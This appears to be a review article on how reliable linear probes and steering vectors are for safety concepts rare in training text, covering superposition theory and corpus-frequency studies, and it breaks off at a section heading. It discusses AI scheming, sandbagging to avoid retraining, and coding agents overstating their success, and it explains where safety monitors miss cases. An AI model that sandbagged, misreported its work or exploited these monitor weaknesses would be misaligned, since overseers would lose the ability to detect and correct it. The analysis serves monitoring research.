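# How reliable probes and steering vectors are for safety concepts that are rare in training text

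## What probes and steering vectors need, and three meanings of rare

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. This list is the token's activation. A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a concept is present in an activation, for example whether the model is lying. A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to the activation while the model runs to strengthen or weaken a concept in the model's behaviour.

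*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. A probe reuses numbers the model already computes, so it adds very little computation. Many of the concepts on which researchers have shown these tools to work, such as sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, come up often in ordinary writing. But some of the dangers that concern safety teams, such as an obscure step in making a weapon or an AI system that fails a test on purpose to avoid being retrained, appear in few documents.

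There is some reason to expect probes and steering vectors to be less reliable for rare concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Merullo and colleagues found the simple internal form that probes depend on in factual relations whose terms often appear together in training text, such as a country and its capital. They did not find it for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. Whether safety concepts follow the same pattern is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what "rare" means.

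### Concepts as directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through a shared vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. One layer can therefore record that a text is in French by adding a particular vector, and a later layer can detect this with a weighted sum.

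Under the linear representation hypothesis, which generalises this picture, models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers every concept a model uses. The weak form covers some concepts, which makes it hard to refute and of little help with any particular one. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one concept at a time. By their definition, a model represents a concept linearly at a given layer, over a given set of texts, if some W and b exist for which Wh + b predicts the concept from the activation h with an average error below a stated tolerance. So a result for truthfulness in one model does not show that another model represents bioweapons knowledge linearly.

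### Reading a concept and adding it

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in the activation, w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as a detection. One common way to find w is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until they separate labelled examples as well as possible. A simpler way is the difference of means: the average activation on examples with the concept, minus the average on examples without it. The same vector, v, can serve for steering, which replaces h with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept.

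In a model whose activations have only two numbers, honest statements might average (1, 1) and lies (4, 2), so the difference of means is (3, 1). With b = −9, the average lie scores 3×4 + 1×2 − 9 = 5 and the average honest statement scores −5. Adding the vector with α = 1 moves the average honest statement from (1, 1) to (4, 2), the average for lies. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) calibrates its steering vectors this way, so that one unit of strength always equals the gap between the two averages.

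Now suppose the model also encodes formal tone, along the direction (1, 1). A very formal honest statement might be at (3, 3), and the probe would score it 3 and raise a false alarm. The weights (0.5, −0.5) with b = 0 avoid this because tone cancels out, so both honest statements score 0 and the average lie scores 1. But (0.5, −0.5) is a poor steering vector, because adding a multiple of it to (1, 1) never gives (4, 2). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the general point that the direction along which a model stores a concept can differ from the best direction for reading it, because a good probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of other concepts.

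In real models, a direction's accuracy as a probe is weak evidence that it will work for steering. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took directions for truth from statements about cities and added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while it judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were almost equal (0.55 and 0.58). Bajwa and Poesio found a similar difference in an 8-billion-parameter model for deception and for high-stakes situations, but the reverse for sycophancy, which they attributed partly to the wording of their sycophancy examples.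 Lee and colleagues make the more general point that a probe shows that information is available in the activation, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If we add a second lie at (3, 2) to the two-number model, the original probe scores the two lies 5 and 2, and the two honest statements −5 and 3. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 0.75.

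AUROC does not depend on how many positives the test set contains, which *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) considers an advantage when comparing models with different error rates. But AUROC does not show how a monitor performs at a particular alarm threshold. To measure that, researchers fix the false positive rate, the share of negatives that trigger the alarm, and report recall, the share of positives caught. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports both AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate. The two can differ a lot. A monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset but caught only 64% of positives with its alarm set for a 5% false positive rate, and 74% at 10%.

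Both measures also depend on the test examples. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes scored a perfect 1.000 on held-out examples in the same format as their training data. The best probe scored 0.706 in an out-of-distribution test where the model played characters with a reason to lie. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that an alarm threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, and that the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful in an independent set of prompts.

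### Three kinds of rarity

One kind of rarity is low pretraining frequency, which means that a concept seldom appears in the text on which a model first trained. For example, a little-known laboratory method for making a pathogen more dangerous might appear in a handful of papers among trillions of words. This rarity can affect how the model represents the concept. The other two kinds concern the people who build the detector and the traffic they use it to monitor.

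Label scarcity means having few known examples to train a probe on. Tyagi and Heimersheim consider a developer with one to three verified cases of a misaligned model and thousands of ordinary transcripts. They imitated that situation by withholding most of the positive examples of spam and dishonesty, neither of which is an obscure subject. In Wu and Wei's tests on simple statements of fact, their main type of probe performed near chance on every model when it had only a few dozen labels. With a million labels, the same type of probe reached an AUROC of about 0.94 on one of those models, which has 72 billion parameters. A researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that this model had no usable representation of truth.

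The base rate is the share of real traffic in which the concept occurs. Scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers or users did not intend, is the usual safety example. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers coherent scheming, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate alert. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, found 698 incidents related to scheming among more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. But they searched for posts on the subject, so the ratio is a poor estimate of how often scheming occurs in ordinary use, and many of the incidents involved only precursors of scheming. Milder dishonesty is more common. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*,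 coding agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset. Even at about that rate, most of a detector's alerts can be false. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 gave about twelve false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases.

Papers often conflate these three meanings, though the same subject can be common in one sense and rare in another. Lying is common in novels, court reports and political news, so a model has plenty of material to learn the concept from. Verified cases of a model scheming on its own initiative are rare both as training labels and as events, so researchers use staged cases instead. For *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI and Apollo Research built test environments and counted covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding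 or distortion of relevant information, as a proxy for scheming. Hardly anyone has written about the obscure laboratory method, but a specialist could produce several hundred labelled questions on it in a few weeks.

### What could be true of a rare concept inside a model

The concept may be absent from the activations, in which case no calculation on them, linear or otherwise, can recover it. A probe can still look successful if the positive and negative examples happen to differ in some other way, such as length or vocabulary.

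The concept may be present but weak or entangled. Models appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions (superposition), so directions overlap, as lying and formal tone did above. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from limited examples can then pick up other things that vary along with the concept, even when the concept is linearly present.

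The concept may be present in a nonlinear form. Suppose it is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and can't be used to probe or steer, even though checking whether the two numbers have the same sign identifies the concept perfectly. A concept that looks nonlinear may still be linear, however. Lee and colleagues recount how Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like a nonlinear code. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" were right 99% of the time, so the code was linear and the first probes had targeted the wrong concept.

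Finally, the model may have no separate representation of the concept and may compose it from common ones. "Deliberately failing a safety test" combines the common concepts of tests, failure and intent. Simply adding their directions would lose some of the meaning, because "the assistant deceives the user" and "the user deceives the assistant" contain the same parts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes that models bind each part to its role, for example "chef" to "object of the sentence", and add up the bound pairs. On short sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", this scheme accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models. Linear probes built from the scheme performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way. A probe may therefore be able to read an unusual combination whenever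 its parts are readable, but these sentences, with their fixed subject, verb and object, are much simpler than a deceptive plan spread over many steps.

| State of the concept | What a linear probe would do | What a steering vector would do |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Score near 0.5 once the test removes accidental cues | Push the model along those cues without producing the concept |
| Weak or entangled | Work, with missed cases and false alarms from neighbouring concepts | Have little effect, or change neighbouring concepts as well |
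| Nonlinear | Miss part or all of it, where a nonlinear probe might succeed | Help on some inputs and fail or backfire on others |
| Composed from common concepts | Respond to the parts, sometimes when only some are present | Strengthen the parts without necessarily combining them correctly |

A low probe score on its own does not show which row applies. It may also reflect nothing more than a shortage of labels.

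### What this means for monitoring, auditing and steering

A safety team that uses a probe for monitoring already knows which danger it is looking for, so it can at least write examples and test the probe on them. If the concept's representation is weak or entangled, the probe will miss more cases at whatever false positive rate the team can tolerate. A composed concept may be good enough if people review the alarms and can discard those triggered by only some of its parts.

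Auditors look for dangers that nobody has specified, so they have no labels and rely on unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from the activations alone. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes picking out the concept of interest from such a set as the main difficulty of unsupervised methods. Rarity makes this harder because a weakly represented concept may never get an entry in the dictionary, and the auditor can't tell that apart from a model that lacks the concept.

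Steering requires the most of a representation, because the direction has to change what the model does. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), an intervention's reliability depends on where the linear hypothesis holds, and in practice directions can drift between layers and are seldom fully independent of one another. Steering can also fail for common concepts. When Bajwa and Poesio steered their model towards deception in the role-playing scenarios, an AI judge's rating of the replies' deceptiveness moved by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, while the coherence rating fell to about 4 or lower at the strongest settings. A failure to steer a rare concept is therefore hard to attribute to rarity unless the same method works for a common concept in the same model.

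## What theory predicts for rare concepts

If a language model stores more concepts than a layer has dimensions, the concepts have to share dimensions, and a rare one might be represented poorly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this sharing in networks small enough to inspect completely. In those networks, a rare concept can keep a direction as long as the layer has room, but when room runs out, a more common concept of equal importance displaces it. Rare concepts also take longer to learn, and a partly learned concept can look like one the layer has no room for.

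### The toy model

The input to the toy network is a list of numbers, one for each feature (the word for a concept in this literature). Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list x into a shorter list h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction along which the network stores one feature. The list b holds constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error, with a weight I for the importance of each feature:

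loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

A feature's importance is how much it helps the network with its task, which for a language model would be predicting text. A safety team may care a great deal about a concept that has little importance in this sense.

The network can store more features than it has dimensions only with the ReLU, and whether it does depends on how often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were active all the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. It helps when features are sparse because two overlapping features are seldom active together,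 and the ReLU can remove much of the interference when only one of them is.

Elhage and colleagues mapped the conditions for superposition in a network with one dimension to represent two features. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often each was active from every input to 1% of inputs. Depending on these settings, the second feature had the dimension to itself, shared it with the first, or was not represented. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

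Larger toy networks behave similarly. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained an eight-dimensional network on 32 features of declining importance. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. When Bal made all features equally important and each feature zero 99% of the time, a 20-dimensional network represented all 160 features, each overlapping slightly with many others.

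### Two features in one dimension

Both features have the same frequency in the phase diagram, but a short calculation shows what happens when one is much rarer. Suppose a common feature is active with probability p₁ and has importance I₁, and a rare feature is active with probability p₂ and has importance I₂. Suppose also that the two are independent, the hidden layer has one dimension, and there are no constants b.

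The network can store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. It then rebuilds the common feature as ReLU(h) and the rare one as ReLU(−h). If only one of them is active, both answers are exact. If the values are 0.7 and 0.2, h is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.5 and 0, so both answers are wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. For two independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6. Both features are active with probability p₁·p₂, which gives

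cost of sharing = p₁·p₂·(I₁ + I₂)/6

Alternatively, the network can keep only the common feature. Its answer for the rare one is then always 0, and the error is the whole value, whose square averages 1/3:

cost of dropping the rare feature = I₂·p₂/3

Both costs contain p₂. Dividing by it shows that sharing is cheaper whenever

p₁ < 2·I₂/(I₁ + I₂)

The rare feature's frequency cancels out because storing a feature that seldom appears helps the network little, but such a feature also seldom interferes with others. Rarity alone should therefore not cause the network to drop it. If the two features are equally important, having them share a dimension is better than dropping the rare one unless the common feature is always active. If the rare feature is a hundredth as important, sharing is better only when the common feature is active less than about 2% of the time.

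The calculation compares natural candidate solutions, not every possible set of weights. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature loss exactly and found another solution, in which the network stores both features in nearly the same direction and confuses them. This happens when both features are frequent and important, so it matters less for rare ones. Restoring the constants b also changes little. The network can then output a dropped feature's average value instead of 0, which lowers the loss to I₂·(p₂/3 − p₂²/4), almost the same as without b when p₂ is small.

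### Competition for the last place

With two rare features, the network can store only one of them alongside the common feature in a single dimension. The dimension has only two directions, and the common feature uses one. Storing both rare features along the other would make them indistinguishable.

Let both candidates have importance I, and let them be active with probabilities p and q, where p is larger. Keeping the more frequent candidate costs p₁·p·(I₁ + I)/6 for the interference and I·q/3 for the one the network drops. Keeping the rarer candidate costs the same with p and q exchanged. It is more expensive by

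(p − q)·[I/3 − p₁·(I₁ + I)/6]

The bracket is positive whenever sharing is worthwhile, so the loss is lower if the network keeps the more frequent candidate. For example, suppose all importances are 1, the common feature is active 10% of the time, and the two candidates are active 1% and 0.1% of the time. The loss is about 0.0007 if the network keeps the more frequent candidate and 0.0034 if it keeps the rarer one. The rarer candidate would have to be almost ten times as important as the other for keeping it to give the lower loss.

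Elhage and colleagues observed the same effect in training. They started with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time and arranged as a pentagon, then made one of them rarer. The other four moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. So a rare feature can overlap more with its neighbours before it is dropped entirely.

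Concepts in real text differ in frequency by much more than a factor of 2.5. But a real layer has far more than two dimensions, so it has room for many more concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably make up much less than one in a million tokens. Models therefore evidently do represent many rare concepts.

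### How much directions must overlap

Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two directions: it is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A concept's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's. For N directions in M dimensions, with N larger than M, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of

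√((N − M)/((N − 1)·M))

or more. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, attribute this limit, the Welch bound, to a 1974 paper by Welch. With 12 concepts and four dimensions it is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

If a neighbour overlaps with a rare concept's direction by 0.43, a probe that reads along that direction scores 1 when the rare concept is present at full strength and 0.43 when only the neighbour is. With two such neighbours present together, the probe would score 0.86, which is more than it scores for the rare concept at half strength. Overlap is symmetrical, but it does more harm to the rarer concept's probe because the common neighbour is often active when the rare concept is absent.

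The bound shrinks quickly in larger spaces. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.016, so geometry alone does not force any two concepts in a large model to overlap much. The bound also applies only to the pair that overlaps most, and it does not imply that rare concepts are the ones that overlap. The prediction that they are comes from how training divides up the space, as when the four common features moved closer to the rare one.

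A linear probe can sometimes recover part of a feature even when it overlaps completely with another. Shi and colleagues analyze a code that represents two features, each either present or absent, in opposite directions. If both are equally frequent, the best linear estimate of either one from h accounts for half of its variance, however rare they are, while a ReLU readout accounts for nearly all of it once both are rare. The gap widens for the rarer feature when the frequencies differ. If one feature is present in 10% of inputs and the other in 0.1%, the same calculation shows that the linear estimate accounts for about 1% of the rarer feature's variance and the ReLU readout for about 90%.

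Those figures make the linear readout look hopeless, but a probe only has to rank inputs or cross a threshold:

| Features present | Share of inputs | h |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.91% | 0 |
| Common only | 9.99% | 1 |
| Rare only | 0.09% | −1 |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 |

Flagging every input where h is below −0.5 detects 90% of the rare feature's appearances with no false alarms, and the AUROC is 0.955. The misses are the inputs where the common feature is also present, so a monitor relying on the same code would miss most appearances of the rare feature if the two usually occurred together.

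### How many concepts a linear code can hold

Garg and colleagues calculated how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read every concept to within a fixed error. Let N be the total number of concepts and k the largest number active at once. A width proportional to k²·log N is enough, and they proved that a width nearly that large is necessary. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest set of concepts consistent with the activation needs a width of only about k·log(N/k).

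Increasing the number of concepts from a million to a billion raises k²·log N by only half, while doubling the number active at once quadruples it. A layer can therefore represent very many rare concepts as long as each text uses few of them. But the proof shows only that a suitable set of directions exists, and it requires the same accuracy for every concept. Training does not reward a network for representing rare concepts as accurately as common ones.

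A more elaborate probe would not help much in this setting. Garg and colleagues found that adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe does not significantly increase the number of concepts a layer can hold. The ReLU made a much bigger difference in the two-feature case because that calculation averages over inputs that seldom contain both features, while the capacity result has to hold for every combination of up to k concepts.

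A layer can also store a concept linearly even when a linear decoder can't recover it. If the layer is wide enough for a nonlinear decoder but too narrow for a linear one, a steering vector for the concept could work even though a linear probe fails to detect it.

Rare combinations of common concepts raise a different problem. Shi and colleagues report a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) on networks whose inputs are features that are present or absent. A single layer with suitable random weights lets a linear probe detect whether any two features are both present, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A probe for an unusual combination, such as a safety test together with an intention to fail it, might therefore succeed on a model that has never learned the combination and doesn't use it.

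### What training reaches

The comparisons above are between finished arrangements, and training may stop before it reaches the best one. In the two-feature case, the part of the loss that depends on the rare feature is proportional to p₂, and so is the average push that training gives to that feature's weight. The rare feature's frequency therefore doesn't affect whether sharing or dropping gives the lower loss, but it does affect how fast the feature is learned. Under plain gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, a feature that is 100 times rarer needs roughly 100 times as many steps.

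While replicating the phase diagram, Bal found that rare features can appear to be in superposition only because training stopped too early, when each had appeared in few batches. One set of networks had 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition when each was zero 95% of the time, and about 82% when each was zero 99% of the time. When Bal trained the same networks for 8,000 steps, every feature got its own dimension.

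Training can also get stuck in a poor geometric arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent had trouble moving from one arrangement to another, so they trained each small network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss. Developers of large language models can rarely do this because of the cost.

Under-training and competition both predict weak representations for rare concepts, but they have different remedies. Under-training depends on how many examples of the concept the model has seen. Competition depends on how common and useful the concept is compared with others, and on how wide the layer is. Training for longer on the same mixture of text should help with under-training because every concept gets more updates, but it should do little about competition because the concepts' relative frequencies stay the same. A wider layer should reduce competition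 but doesn't supply the missing examples.

### Why concepts become linear at all

The toy networks are built to store each feature along a direction. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked why a language model would do the same. In their mathematical model, yes-or-no concepts determine the next word. The preceding text settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so both "king" and "queen" can follow.

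At its last layer, a language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the activation h and a vector u for that word. The log odds of "king" over "queen" are therefore h·(u_king − u_queen). If the model has learned the same odds of male over female for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman" in every context that leaves gender open, then u_king − u_queen and u_man − u_woman have the same dot product with the activation in each of those contexts. The two differences are therefore equal within the space those activations span, so gender has a single direction there.

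A rare concept can meet this frequency condition. Odds of one in 10,000 would do as well as even odds, provided the model has learned them correctly and they are the same in every context that leaves the concept open. But the odds of a rare concept are hard to learn. In 10,000 examples of one kind of context, a one-in-10,000 concept appears once on average and has a 37% chance of never appearing. A model that learned the odds separately for each kind of context would end up with very uneven estimates. Generalising from one context to another would reduce the problem, but the theorem doesn't specify by how much.

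Jiang and colleagues also proved that gradient descent favours linear structure even when the odds do not match. When a context settles the value of a concept, the model has to push the probability of words with the opposite value towards zero. In a simplified version of this task, the differences between the vectors of paired words all turn towards a common direction as training continues indefinitely. This result is less reassuring for a rare concept, because a finite training run contains few contexts that settle it.

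Their simulations support the general argument but barely test rarity. With three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, and linear structure survived when the researchers left out some contexts and some combinations of concepts. But they chose probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 to govern each concept, so no concept was rare.

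The proofs also apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, but probing and steering for sentiment tend to work best in the middle layers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, add that the theory does not explain why some concepts become linear and others do not. They cite Ethayarajh and colleagues, who studied older models that give each word one fixed vector and linked linear structure in them to conditions on how often the relevant words occur. It is unclear how those conditions carry over to modern language models.

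### Correlated concepts and unknown numbers

Most of the toy results are for features that occur independently, whereas real concepts are correlated. For example, a text about deliberately failing a safety test is almost always also about testing, and usually about concealment.

Elhage and colleagues tested a simple case of correlation in which two features are always active in the same inputs. The network stored the two features at right angles when it had enough dimensions and side by side when it had fewer. With fewer still, it merged them into one direction, which preserved their combined strength but lost the difference between them. If something similar happened to a rare safety concept and a common concept that accompanies it, a probe for the rare concept might detect little more than the common one. However, the two features in each pair were equally frequent, so the experiment did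 not show what happens when one is common and the other only occasionally appears with it.

Overlap between features can also be useful when the features are correlated. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which related features helped the network reconstruct one another. The features also formed clusters and rings like those other researchers have reported in language models. In such a model, a high cosine similarity between a rare concept and its neighbour would not necessarily mean that the neighbour was masking it.

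The formulas also require the number of concepts, N, and the frequency and importance of each one, all of which are unknown for any large language model. Elhage and colleagues list the frequency and importance curves of real models among their open questions. The shape of those curves matters. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) found a different geometry in a toy network when frequencies fell steeply from the most common feature to the rarest. Researchers can count words in a corpus, but a word is only a proxy for a concept, and one rare concept may appear under many names.

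Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks, but are much less sure that the exact geometry and the course of training will. The 2.5-fold difference that removed a feature from the pentagon and the 8,000 steps that fixed the under-training can't be used as thresholds for a language model. Finding such a threshold, if one exists, requires counts from a real training corpus and measurements on the model trained on it.

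## Counting concepts in the corpus and tracking them through training

Researchers can count how often a concept appears in a model's training text only if the developers have published that text. Merullo and colleagues used OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on a corpus called Dolma, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on a corpus called the Pile. The link they found between frequency and linear structure concerns facts about things like countries, companies, musicians and stars. No one appears to have published a similar comparison for scheming, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or a specific hazardous procedure.

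### Testing whether a relation is linear

A fact such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" connects a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (the trumpet) through a relation (playing an instrument). *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of whether a model maps the subject to the object linearly. Merullo and colleagues adopted this test with small changes.

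The test uses two activations. One, s, comes from a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name. The other, o, comes from the last layer at the end of the prompt, where the model picks the next token. Let F stand for everything the model computes in between, so that o = F(s). F is nonlinear, but close to any one subject s₀ a linear formula approximates it:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. In one dimension, it is the slope. For F(s) = s² and s₀ = 3, the slope is 6 and the formula becomes 9 + 6(s − 3). This gives 9.6 at s = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61, and 21 at s = 5, where the true value is 25.

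A linear formula therefore works near the subject that supplied it, whatever the relation. The relation itself counts as linear only if one formula works for all its subjects. To find out, researchers compute J and F(s) for eight subjects and average the results:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

LRE(s) = βWs + b

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. W tends to underestimate how much o changes from one subject to another, and the constant β corrects for this.

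The map then gets two scores on new subjects. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the full model give the same most likely next token, whether or not that token is correct. Causality is the share of attempts in which the map can be used to change the model's answer. For example, to make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, researchers take the final activation o′ for Cat Stevens, a guitarist, and work backwards to an edit that should produce it:

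Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. The attempt succeeds if adding Δs to the activation for Miles Davis makes "guitar" the model's most likely next token. Faithfulness is close to what a probe needs, and causality is close to what a steering vector needs. Merullo and colleagues relied mainly on causality because models early in training often give the same answer to nearly every question, and a model that does this can have a high faithfulness score.

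Hernandez and colleagues found maps that matched GPT-J's output for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations they tried. They tested only facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain why the maps failed for some relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive.

### How linearity rises with frequency

Merullo and colleagues used the 25 factual relations in the same dataset, which contain 10,488 different subjects and objects. They excluded one relation from the analysis because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". For the OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the block of text a model processes at one time. For GPT-J, they used an existing index that counts co-occurrences in whole documents. Neither method checks whether the text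 states the fact, but earlier research had found co-occurrence to be a good substitute for factual relations.

They also tracked the OLMo models across eight checkpoints, which are copies that the developers saved during training. The earliest was trained on 41 billion tokens and the last on 2 trillion.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred. The correlation was lower for the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Causality scores averaged above 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues treated as nearly perfectly linear, once the average passed about 1,000 co-occurrences per subject-object pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Some relations below these levels also had high scores, so a low count does not rule out a linear map.

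It made little difference when in training a relation reached the threshold. If a relation reached it by the first checkpoint, about 2% of the way through training, the model was very likely to have a good linear map for it already. The thresholds are also low relative to the size of the corpus. In OLMo-7B's training corpus, 1,000 co-occurrences amount to one per 2 billion tokens.

The OLMo results fit under-training better than competition, the other explanation from the toy networks, because relations became linear as their total counts rose while their shares of the text stayed roughly constant. The results don't rule out competition, since the relations with the highest counts also had the largest shares. The difference between OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B fits both explanations, because a larger model has more room and may also learn more from each example.

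*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker correlation in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. Across 28 relations, co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at 0.46. The frequency of the object alone correlated more strongly, at 0.57, and the frequency of the subject only weakly, at 0.14. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.82, because the paper scored faithfulness instead of causality, compared rankings instead of raw values, and counted co-occurrences by whole document. But they are a reason not to assume that the earlier correlation holds for all language models.

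Another measure predicted faithfulness better than any of the counts. Rohweder and colleagues used the subject's activation to estimate how readily the model would mention the right answer after the neutral prompt "X is known for". The estimate had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, even though it used no information about the relation. Frequency probably affects which facts the model mentions readily, but so do the subject's other associations. For example, an industrial chemical could appear beside the name of a weapon thousands of times, and the model might still associate the chemical more strongly with many other things.

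Comparisons between relations are also weak because relations differ in much more than frequency. In OLMo 3 7B, the map from athletes to their sports had a faithfulness of 0.95, while the map from people to their fathers had a faithfulness of 0.07. Athletes may well co-occur with their sports more often than people do with their fathers, but there are also only a few sports to choose from, whereas nearly every person in the dataset has a different father.

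Rohweder and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of frequency by testing within a single relation. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model named both cities correctly. Nine came from the original dataset, and the researchers added the other 13, which are rarer in text. The linear map gave the right capital for seven of the nine and five of the 13, and the results for largest cities were the same. Its mistakes included Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. We would expect such mistakes if a rare subject's own facts are weak and its better-known associations determine the output. With only 22 countries, though, a gap this size could be due to chance.

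### When the model is right and the map is wrong

The relation between a star and its constellation is the most interesting exception in the OLMo-7B results. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, far below 1,000. Yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples, while the linear map's causality score was 44%. The relation between products and the companies that make them also had low counts and a similar gap.

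One interpretation is that the model recalls rare facts in a way that a linear map doesn't capture. If so, a model could answer questions about an obscure hazard correctly even when the usual linear tools detect little trace of it. A team monitoring the model then couldn't assume that a probe would work just because the model answers correctly.

There are also less worrying interpretations. Rohweder and colleagues found that many of the star names in the dataset are ambiguous to OLMo 3. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the model's strongest associations were with machining and manufacturing, where CNC refers to computer-controlled machine tools. "Cnc" is also the astronomers' abbreviation for the constellation Cancer, so a model could answer correctly by expanding the abbreviation, without having learned anything about that star. If so, the true number of relevant examples is much higher than 21,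 because every text that explains the abbreviation counts. The model would also derive the answer from the name instead of retrieving a stored fact, and a map fitted to eight stars might not transfer to others.

The fitting method could also cause a poor score. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained linear probes on larger sets of examples for each relation instead of averaging eight Jacobians. On an independent set of facts that the models could recall, the probes identified the first token of the right answer 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. So a poor score from an eight-example map does not prove that the information is nonlinear. Settling that question requires direct tests for nonlinear codes.

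### From facts to safety concepts

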